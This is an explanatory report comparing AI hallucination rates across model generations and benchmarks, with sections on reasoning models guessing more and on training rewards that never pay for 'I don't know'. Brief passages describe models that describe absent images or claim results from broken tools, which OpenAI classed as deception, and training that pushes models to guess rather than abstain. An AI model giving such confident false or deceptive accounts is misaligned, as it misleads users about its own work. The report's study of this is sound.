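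Grading rules also differ between tests, and are sometimes inconsistent within one. If a model names both the right person and a wrong one and says it isn't sure, SimpleQA's rules count the answer as incorrect, while AA-Omniscience's rules class a very similar case as not attempted. AA-Omniscience's rules also accept "100.2 million" as correct when the official answer is 100 million, but give "28.1 million" only partial credit when the official answer is 28 million. Such details probably affect few questions, but a new grading model may grade those questions differently, and Artificial Analysis changed its grading model twice in 2026.

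### Do the tests agree with one another?

If all these benchmarks measured one underlying tendency to hallucinate, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Often they don't. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, had models write short descriptions of people, places and works drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and include three particular facts about each. Three leading models of 2025 appear both there and in AA-Omniscience:

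| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience: wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 81% | 64% | 48% |
| KGHaluBench: rate of incorrect facts | 24% | 24% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.1 has the lowest rate in the first row and the highest in the second. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the reasoning settings may have differed. But the definitions alone could produce such a reversal, because Robertson and colleagues count a requested fact as incorrect if the description leaves it out, even though an omission isn't a hallucination.

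Whether larger models hallucinate less also depends on the test. This matters because growth in model size, rather than hallucination research, is one of the main possible explanations for any improvement. On TruthfulQA in 2021, larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. On AA-Omniscience, larger models are more accurate, but they don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. On KGHaluBench, the share of attempted descriptions that didn't even fit their subject averaged 55% for small models and 12% for the big companies' models.

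### Which comparisons across years are sound?

The best evidence comes from running old and new models on the same questions, with the same grader and settings, and publishing the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers. OpenAI's 2025 system card comes close, reporting results for GPT-5 models beside those of their predecessors. However, OpenAI chose which tests to include, and it used the latest version of older models still in service, which can affect the comparison. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly. The system card reports 44% correct and 52% wrong for a model with the same name. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime, though some of the difference may come from how it ran the test.

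Figures from one test are still usable when their denominators differ, because readers can calculate w from the accuracy and the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. But figures from different tests can't be joined into a trend. For example, one model was untruthful on 42% of TruthfulQA's questions in 2021 and another answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly in 2025, but these percentages aren't comparable even though they are close.

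A test can also change while keeping its name. In November 2025, Vectara replaced its original short documents with a larger set that includes much longer ones, so leaderboard scores from before and after that date should not be compared directly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. For this version, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected or clarified faulty ones. It warns that the scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1.

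Older scores can still be useful after such a break. Artificial Analysis found that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on version 1 because the easy questions are gone, so a rise from the old version to the new one probably understates the improvement. The best index was 4.8 at launch in November 2025 and 54 on version 1.1 about a year later. But the index alone can't show whether the newer models knew more or abstained more, so a comparison also needs their accuracy and w.

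## Did hallucination rates fall from one model generation to the next?

On tests that stayed the same, a new model usually gave fewer false answers than the one it replaced. But the falls ranged from a few percentage points to more than four fifths, and some new models did worse. Companies testing their own products reported most of the largest falls.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI reported the first large fall in hallucination rates in March 2022, eight months before it released ChatGPT. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with further training. On grounded tasks such as summarising, OpenAI's reviewers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. The two families came in the same sizes, so model size can't explain the difference.

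GPT-4 followed in March 2023. On OpenAI's internal tests, which nobody outside the company could repeat, it scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding statements that a supplied text didn't support.

Outside researchers tested the same two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on medical references. Chelli and colleagues (2024) took 11 published systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a medical question, and asked three chatbots to find the studies that belonged in each. They counted a reference as hallucinated if it had at least two of the title, first author and year wrong. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

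The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is uncertain. GPT-3.5 invented 55 of its 139 references and GPT-4 invented 34 of 119. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two models were equally prone to inventing references. The real uncertainty is larger because all of each model's references came from just 11 reviews. The gap between Bard and the other two models is far too large to be chance, and in 2023 a user's choice of company mattered much more than the choice between one generation and the next.

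### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI has published the longest series of comparisons between its own successive models. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the fast model gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking replaced o3. OpenAI gave old and new models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, and had an automatic grader look for factual errors. OpenAI reported these reductions:

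| | Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% fewer |
| gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 | 65% lower | 78% fewer |

These results are probably the most relevant to ordinary users, because the prompts resemble what people ask. The second row slightly overstates GPT-5's improvement. o3 had hallucinated more than the model before it on some of OpenAI's tests, so part of the 65% reduction only reversed that increase.

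On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long, detailed answers, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, whether or not it could browse. On SimpleQA's short questions the same pair hardly differed:

| SimpleQA, share of all questions | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 54% | 55% | 44% | 46% |
| Answered wrongly | 46% | 40% | 52% | 47% |

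OpenAI aimed its training at complex, open-ended questions, which partly explains why errors fell by four fifths on those and by about an eighth on SimpleQA. The format also matters, because a model writing a biography can leave out an uncertain date without raising its error rate, but on SimpleQA it must either guess or abstain. Some of the fivefold improvement could therefore come from models leaving out uncertain details rather than having learned more facts. That would still be an improvement for readers, provided the answers remained useful.

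OpenAI also tested how the models responded when they lacked an image or a working tool that they needed. When it removed the images from a set of questions about images, it classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive and 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. When it gave the models browsing tools that didn't work, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI reports these results as "deception", but describing an image that isn't there is a hallucination by any ordinary definition.

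These falls are large but should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on very similar situations. It disabled tools and deleted parts of requests, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built, the abstention rate on unanswerable or faulty questions rose only from 44% to 53%. The trained behavior seems to have carried over only slightly to unfamiliar questions.

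### After GPT-5

Progress after GPT-5 was uneven. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a later fast model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors (The Verge, May 2026).

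OpenAI again used flagged conversations to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often responses contained any factual error and how often they repeated the particular error the user had complained about. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and the gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it picked conversations in which models tend to hallucinate.

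The choice of conversations may also favour the newer model. Users flagged these conversations for mistakes by earlier models, so they over-represent those models' weak spots. If one model is bad at football results and another is equally bad at film credits, the second will look much better on questions flagged by users of the first, although neither is more reliable overall. How much this helps Astra depends on whether the flagged mistakes came from Sol or from older models, and OpenAI says only that they came from its "prior models". The result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed known problems, but weaker evidence about errors that nobody has reported yet.

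More attention went to an "internal hallucination benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, on which Sol scored 12.2% and Astra 4.2%. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in the model's hallucination rate, but it isn't clear what the percentages are a share of or what kind of falsehood they count. Elsewhere, the announcement describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. Since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2, the benchmark may well measure those statements rather than errors about the world.

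The published figures also changed on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The first copies listed Astra at 4.2%. A copy from about two hours after the announcement listed Astra at 2% and Sol at 9.4%, and by the next day both figures were back to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the way it is run. That is fair, but here a few points separate a threefold improvement from a nearly fivefold one. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives barely any details of the test and omits even the number of questions.

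### What an outside tester found

AA-Omniscience is the best check on the companies' own reports. Its first version used the same questions from November 2025 until October 2026. Because its "hallucination rate" leaves out correct answers, the table also gives wrong answers as a share of all questions:

| Model | Answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
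|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-5 | at most 45% | 81% | at least 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | about 35% | 51% | about 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

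Several of these entries were calculated from the test's other published figures. The limits for GPT-5 follow from its index, which was zero or below at launch.

The cleanest comparison is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Google model released three months before it. The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between the two, and Artificial Analysis lists the newer model's rate at 50%. Accuracy barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same knowledge as its predecessor but gave far fewer wrong answers because it guessed less often.

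Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose by about ten points and the share of questions answered wrongly fell by about eleven percentage points.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, but wrong answers as a share of all questions fell from at least 45% to 37% because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly. GPT-5.1 had given even fewer wrong answers because it abstained much more often, but OpenAI's later models abstained less. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5, so the company's results and the outside tester's disagreed on whether GPT-5.1 was an improvement.

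GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest hallucination rate of OpenAI's models in this series, at 92%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's rate was 51% at its highest reasoning setting, and that its accuracy was four points higher than Sol's. If Astra answered about 60% of the questions correctly, it answered about 20% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Sol. This independent test therefore supports OpenAI's claim that Astra makes fewer factual errors than Sol. But GPT-5.1 also had a rate of 51% ten months earlier, so the drop only reversed the increase since then, though Astra has much more knowledge than GPT-5.1.

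For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model in September 2026, the rate works out to about 73%, twice that of Claude Opus 4.7. But the share of questions it answered incorrectly was only about four percentage points higher than Opus's, while the share it answered correctly was about 21 points higher.

In April 2026, the lowest rate Jackson and colleagues listed was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, compared with 64% for Grok 4. By September the lowest rate they listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. It must have reached that rate by abstaining, not by knowing the answers. Some entries also look like mistakes. In early 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis showed a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.1, which it had put at 48% a few months before.

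### Gemini 4 and the change of questions

The lowest rates for leading models come from Google's Gemini 4 family, in the last months of 2026. Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. One news site has given 4.2% for Carbon, perhaps by confusing it with Argon. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% a year earlier, but the figures are not directly comparable because the newer ones come from version 1.1 of the test, which has different questions.

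One model helps to bridge the two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 took both, at the same settings:

| Share of all questions | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1: correct | 67% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1: wrong | 24% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: wrong | 22% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon: wrong | – | about 5% |

The new questions changed Fable's share of wrong answers by about two points. The gap between the two Gemini models is about 17 points, so the change of questions is unlikely to account for most of it. Fable's results alone aren't enough to convert scores from one version to the other, and most models scored lower on version 1.1, while Fable scored slightly higher. Still, a large fall between the two Gemini models seems very likely.

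Carbon, too, combined a low hallucination rate with many correct answers. Its published scores imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the older and generally easier set. Argon abstained more often. Its place on the leaderboard implies that it answered no more than about 48% correctly and at most about 4% wrongly. The hallucination rate nearly tripled from Argon to Carbon, but most people would probably still prefer Carbon, because it gave at least ten more correct answers per hundred questions and one to three more wrong ones.

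### Summaries

The tests so far mostly cover facts about the world. For grounded tasks, the longest public series of results is Vectara's leaderboard. In November 2023, it showed that GPT-4 hallucinated in 3.0% of summaries and GPT-3.5 in 3.5%. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that two years later, on the same collection of short documents, the rate was about 1.4% for GPT-5 and below 1% for the best models.

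That suggests the hallucination rate halved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the true improvement is uncertain, because Vectara had in the meantime replaced the model that checks the summaries, which changed the scores of old models too.

Then Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, and GPT-5's rate went above 10%, though the model hadn't changed. The old documents were so easy for the leading models that nearly all of them scored well, which hid how often they hallucinated on long reports or contracts. The low rates of 2025 were accurate only for short texts.

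### Why invented citations kept spreading

The best evidence suggests that more hallucinations are turning up in the world, although one might expect fewer if newer models hallucinate less. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers to see whether the cited works exist.

The researchers compared each title with two large databases of academic work, and used a language model to set aside references to things like news articles and to clean up badly extracted titles. They looked up what remained on Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a check because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured the failure rate before chatbots, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the excess since then as hallucinations by language models.

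The excess rose sharply from 2023 and fastest from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Estimated hallucinated references, as a share of all references |
|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% |

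Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections for all of 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The growth showed no sign of levelling off. Fields in which authors use language models more also had more of these references, which supports the view that the models are the main cause. Many papers had a few invented references each, so a few reckless authors can't account for them.

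As with invented citations in court, this is compatible with better models. The number of invented references that end up in papers depends on three things:

invented references in papers = references taken from models × share that are invented × share that authors fail to catch

Suppose that in one year scientists take 100,000 references from chatbots, 40% are invented, and the scientists catch 90% of the invented ones before publication. Then 4,000 invented references get into print. Two years later, only 5% are invented, but scientists take two million references from chatbots. If they still catch 90% of the invented ones, 10,000 get into print. The hallucination rate has fallen by seven eighths, but the number of published hallucinations has more than doubled. That number grows further if scientists also become less careful because the models are usually right.

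Zhao and colleagues can't observe the first or third quantity directly, so we can't tell from their study whether the rate at which models invent references rose or fell. The timing is consistent with growing use. They suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that fill in citations automatically. Many people also use older or cheaper models than those at the top of the leaderboards, so improvements in the top models can take a while to affect the average paper.

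Moderators and journals caught only some of the non-existent references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version. The study counts only references to titles that don't exist, so it leaves out cases where a model cites a real paper for a claim that isn't in it, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect. Scientific references are among the easiest statements to verify, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors in government reports or company documents.

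### The record in one table

| Series | Who measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Fell** | | |
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT: outputs with made-up information, grounded tasks | OpenAI | 41% to 21% of outputs |
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main: wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts | OpenAI | 26% lower share of claims |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking: wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts | OpenAI | 65% lower share of claims |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking: SimpleQA | OpenAI | Wrong answers from 46% to 40% of all questions |
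| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant: high-stakes prompts | OpenAI | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro: AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers from 39% to 22% of all questions |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7: AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers from 31% to 20% of all questions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers from 92% to 51% of questions not answered correctly |
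| **Did not fall, or not clearly** | | |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: invented medical references | Chelli and colleagues | 39.6% to 28.6% of references, possibly by chance |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1: OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI | Slightly worse |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers from 81% to 92% of questions not answered correctly |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1: AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers from 20% to 24% of all questions, with far more correct ones |
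| Non-existent references in scientific papers | Zhao and colleagues | Rose to between 0.2% and 1.9% of references by August 2025 |
| **Cannot be compared directly** | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (88%) and Gemini 4 Argon (4%): AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | Different questions; a large fall is very likely, its size unknown |
| Vectara's old and new leaderboards | Vectara | Different documents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (12.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (4.2%): internal benchmark | OpenAI | Same test, but unclear what it counts |

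## Why did some reasoning models hallucinate more in 2025?

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that gave false answers much more often than their predecessor o1 on one of the company's own tests. The main reason is probably that they abstained less often. Later experiments on other models suggest that reasoning training can easily have this effect, and that developers can prevent it.

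### What OpenAI measured

The test, PersonQA, asks questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for it and for SimpleQA:

| Share of all questions, unless noted | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PersonQA** | | | |
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
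| **SimpleQA** | | | |
| Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| Wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI published figures for correct and wrong answers without saying what the wrong-answer figures are a share of. The two figures never add up to more than 100%, so the wrong-answer figures are probably shares of all questions. The other rows depend on that assumption.

On this reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every hundred than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI gave a similar explanation at the time, saying that o3 makes more claims overall and therefore more correct and more false ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It also wrote that "more research is needed" to understand the cause.

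The result got a lot of press, perhaps more than it deserved. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details of PersonQA and doubted that the change from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3 justified dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, which is public, the rise from o1 to o3 was only seven percentage points. Reasoning models also weren't always worse than ordinary ones. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a news article, gives PersonQA rates for two non-reasoning models, 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. o1 did better than both, and o3 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o.

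### Other developers' reasoning models

Some of them showed the same problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, on six sets of prompts that ask for long answers. The averages were:

| | Unsupported claims, as a share of all claims | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45% | 30.7 |
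| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 55% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 62% | 27.3 |

QwQ fits OpenAI's explanation because it made more true claims as well as more false ones. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit, because its answers contained fewer true claims than its counterpart's and a larger share of false ones. Something other than making more claims therefore contributed to its hallucinations.

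On short questions, R1 looks better. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that it answered 28.5% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The paper compared 12 such pairs, grouped by training method. All four reasoning models trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate. Most of those trained with only one of these steps became less accurate. One small model, MiMo-7B, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on a set of trivia questions after reinforcement learning alone.

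Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, but a model that abstains less can give both more correct answers and more wrong ones, as o3 did compared with o1. The 12 pairs also differ in their training data and rewards, so the missing step may not be why the weaker models did worse.

### Does longer reasoning produce more guesses?

The cleanest way to test whether longer reasoning increases hallucination is to vary only how long the same model reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) did this with 14 reasoning models on three closed-book tests, with most of the models told to answer only if sure. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce wrong answers, and for several it made results worse. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points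 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and by about 12 for o3-mini.

Nearly all of the increase came from attempting more questions. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions on which it had abstained after brief reasoning. Grok-3 mini was one of the few models that gave fewer wrong answers after longer reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead of finding the right one.

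There is a simple reason why more reasoning doesn't help much here. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays:

information about the truth in the answer ≤ information about the truth in the trained model

More reasoning can't raise that limit. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the share attempted times the share of attempts that are wrong, so a model that attempts more questions without learning anything new gives more wrong answers. A search tool removes the limit because the model can look up new information. On a set of hard research questions, longer reasoning with search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 17% to 8% of all questions. Without search, longer reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

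These experiments show what longer reasoning does in a finished model. They can't show why training made o3 readier to answer than o1.

### Rewards that never pay for "I don't know"

Suppose a model in training gets 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If every training problem has an answer, as in most sets of maths problems, the model can never gain points by abstaining.

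*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested four small open models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. After training, all four abstained much less often on unanswerable questions. On maths problems with missing or contradictory information, one version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

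The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. The same model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable problems. It also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with the standard training. The smallest model hardly improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

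This is the most direct evidence that the choice of problems and rewards causes the damage. It doesn't show how much each contributes, because Shi and colleagues added the unanswerable problems and the reward for abstaining together. The 99% also calls for some caution because all the answerable questions in the study were maths problems. The model may have learned to abstain on factual questions in general, including ones it could have answered.

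*AbstentionBench*, a paper from Meta, covers many more kinds of question. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the user hasn't given the dog's weight. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

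That average covers only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. Tülu 3 is a better test of reinforcement learning because its developers released a version after each step of post-training. Its abstention mostly improved over the first two steps, then got worse after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

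The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the chain of thought, and then kept going. It also compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered answerable questions and how well they abstained on unanswerable ones. Part of this difference could come from better answering. But when a model writes that a question lacks a crucial number and still answers it, the cause isn't a failure to notice that the number is missing.

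### Size, early errors and memorised falsehoods

o4-mini's small size helps explain its 36% accuracy on PersonQA, since smaller models know fewer facts. But size explains little of its hallucination rate, because a model can abstain when it doesn't know an answer. Less than three months earlier, o3-mini, another small model, had a hallucination rate of 14.8% on PersonQA, slightly better than o1. It is very unlikely to have known the answers to the rest of the questions, so it almost certainly abstained often. On AbstentionBench, too, abstention hardly changed between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

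Models may also build on an early mistake during a long chain of thought. Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe a case where gpt-oss-20b first wrote that someone had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through short chains and 17% of the way through long ones. But the long chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text in them, which weakens the second finding.

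*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classed 89% of 484 wrong maths solutions as cases of an early error that the model went on to defend. Because that figure covers only wrong solutions, it doesn't measure how often long reasoning corrects an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. Yao and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its accuracy on trivia from 61% to 65%, so in that test reasoning corrected more answers than it made wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that reasoning also overturned some answers that Qwen3 models had got right without it.

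A more recent idea is that models memorise falsehoods from their own reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a correct final answer earns a reward for the whole output, including any false statements in the reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) collected such statements from six open models during training and turned them into multiple-choice questions. The models became 4.8 points more likely to pick the false statement if training had rewarded it, but only 0.2 points more likely if it came from questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning made almost no difference. The models also became about 7% less likely to abstain when asked about these false facts.

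The comparison with untrained questions convincingly shows that the effect exists. But the effect is small, and picking a false option from a list isn't the same as stating it unprompted. The effect can hardly explain a doubling of the hallucination rate from o1 to o3.

The experiments support reduced abstention as the explanation much better than they support a loss of knowledge. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which a single change improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable on facts. They found none. Their standard is strict, and they point out that the lack of such a comparison doesn't prove the absence of harm. But it does mean that nobody has shown that better reasoning has to make a model less reliable on facts.

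### Why the rise didn't last

GPT-5, released less than four months after o3, made far fewer false claims than o3 in OpenAI's tests. It was also a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, so that kind of training can't by itself prevent a lower hallucination rate. OpenAI had changed its training goals, including by rewarding models for admitting failure, and the smaller GPT-5 reasoning model abstained from answering far more often than o4-mini.

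Chen and colleagues published a similar result. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason, rewarding it for supported claims and useful answers. The share of its claims that were unsupported fell from 55% to 32%, and its answers contained more true claims than before.

OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about o3's training to prove that rewards for guessing caused its high hallucination rate. The cause was probably something the company could change in post-training, because the recovery took only four months and a lack of knowledge would have been harder to fix in that time. However, some of OpenAI's 2026 models guessed more again.

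### What the rise says about the research

o3 and o4-mini came out in the third year after ChatGPT, when researchers were publishing more on hallucination than ever. If the volume of research drove rates down by itself, the rate at a leading company shouldn't have doubled from one reasoning model to the next. One bad generation can't show that the research had no effect, because o3 might have been worse still without it. But it does rule out the simple view that more papers reliably mean fewer hallucinations. A change in how developers trained their models outweighed whatever the papers contributed.

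A defender of the research can reply, with some justification, that the remedy existed and OpenAI didn't use it. Researchers had published the general idea before o3's release. Shi and colleagues based their reward on a 2024 paper about training models to be honest, and OpenAI's own SimpleQA paper had suggested a penalty for wrong answers six months before o3. But the studies that attributed the problem specifically to reasoning training, including those by Shi, Yao and the AbstentionBench team, all appeared after the release, too late to serve as a warning.

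In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, training on the unanswerable problems also lowered most models' accuracy on ordinary maths by a few points, and by up to ten points on one set of competition problems. A company competing on maths scores might well decide against such training for that reason.

The reply defends the quality of the research but weakens the case that it lowered hallucination rates. If OpenAI had a working remedy and left it out of o3, the research did nothing for people who used that model. If OpenAI then applied the remedy to GPT-5, the research may deserve some credit for the lower hallucination rate, but so may the embarrassing headlines of April 2025, which gave the company an obvious reason to fix the problem.

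## Do tests that reward guessing keep hallucination alive?

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none, and argued that a main reason these errors survive post-training is that tests reward guessing. The second claim is harder to check because it depends on how companies choose which models to release. Models do respond to such rewards in experiments, but there is little direct evidence of how much the tests shape commercial models.

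### Errors from error-free text

The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Kalai and colleagues take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into V valid ones and E errors. They then imagine a quiz. Half its items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz if it labels a statement valid whenever it assigns the statement a probability above 1 ÷ E. The theorem is:

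error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of quiz items it labels wrongly. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, which measures the difference between how often the model's output lands above the 1 ÷ E threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

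The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the quiz:

- The model may label an error valid. Each error makes up 1 ÷ 2E of the quiz, but the model produces this one with a probability above 1 ÷ E, so it is at least twice as common in the output as in the quiz.
- The model may label a valid statement an error, because it assigns the statement too low a probability. Valid items fill only half the quiz, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the share of the quiz lost in this way. A calibrated model's output falls below the threshold about as often as real text does. Valid statements can supply at most V ÷ E of that low-probability output, so the rest must be errors.

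Suppose, for example, that someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V ÷ E is about half a percent. The model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is near one half. If the text it imitates normally gives a date, its error rate on such questions will be close to 100%.

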